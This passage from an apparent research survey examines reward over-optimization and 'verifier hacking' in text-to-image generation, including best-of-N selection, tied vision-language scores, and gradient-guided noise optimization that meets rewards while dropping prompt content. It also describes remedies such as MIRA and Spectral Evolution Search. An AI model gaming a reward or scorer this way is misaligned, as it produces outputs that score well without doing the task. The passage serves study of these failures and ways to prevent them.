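Selecting by the aesthetic score slightly lowered the CLIP score, and selecting by the CLIP score slightly lowered the aesthetic score, but the overall rating rose in every case. On prompts that tested composition, selecting by the aesthetic score did more harm, lowering texture accuracy from 0.629 to 0.583. Ma and colleagues say the effect is mild because selection returns only images the unchanged model would have produced, whereas fine-tuning can collapse the model onto a single high-scoring mode.

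Results from other generators are mixed. *Visual Autoregressive Models Beat Diffusion Models on Inference Time Scaling* (2025) calls verifier hacking prevalent in search with Infinity, an autoregressive model like Janus-Pro. *(1D) Ordered Tokens Enable Efficient Test-Time Search* (2026) tested eight scorers, including the model's own likelihood, on another autoregressive generator. Each scorer did best on its own measure, but search with any of them beat the baseline across measures. In *IMUG-Bench* (2026), image scores peaked after one or two rounds of a model checking its own image and trying again, while best-of-$N$ scores generally kept improving up to five images.

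Coarse scores also limit selection. In *Flash-BoN* (Rawal, Shirkavand and colleagues, 2026), a vision-language model rated large pools of images from 1 to 10. For over 80% of prompts, several images tied for the top score, so the final choice was effectively random. These ties prevent strong over-optimization but also waste much of the search.

Improving the scorer helps both selection and training. Su and colleagues used their scorer to choose among 50 images from a fast version of FLUX and reached 78.1% on GenEval, compared with 75.7% for the next-best scorer. DiffusionNFT also did better on GenEval with their scorer as the reward than with the other scorers they tested.

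### Searching with the reward's gradient

Selection becomes much more aggressive when the reward's gradient guides it. Direct noise optimization (DNO) backpropagates the gradient through the frozen generator to repeatedly adjust the sampling noise for a single image. In *MIRA*, Zhai, Singh and colleagues (2025) prompted Stable Diffusion 1.5 for a fly and used DNO to raise the aesthetic score. The resulting image scored highly but contained no fly. When they rewarded darkness, the image became almost black and the white cat in the prompt disappeared. Rewarding small file size produced a nearly blank image.

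DNO already penalises improbable noise, and this penalty needs no surrogate because the noise is Gaussian and its density has a simple formula. The penalty failed because a small, plausible change to the noise can produce a very different picture.

MIRA, the proposed remedy, penalises an approximate KL divergence between the images from the original and the adjusted noise. In one study, 100 participants preferred its images to DNO's in 80% of comparisons on Stable Diffusion 1.5. In a separate study on the larger SDXL, the figure was only 56%. MIRA also reached lower rewards on the aesthetic task, so some of its advantage there may come from optimising less.

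*Spectral Evolution Search* (Ye, Duan and colleagues, 2026) attributes the damage from gradients to fine, high-frequency patterns that raise the score without improving the picture. Their method freezes the fine detail of the starting noise and searches only its coarse structure, without gradients. They argue that this blocks the adversarial directions, much as flattening the reward was meant to do for DRaFT and ReFL. Because the method avoids both gradients and changes to the fine detail, its results cannot show which of the two causes the hacking.
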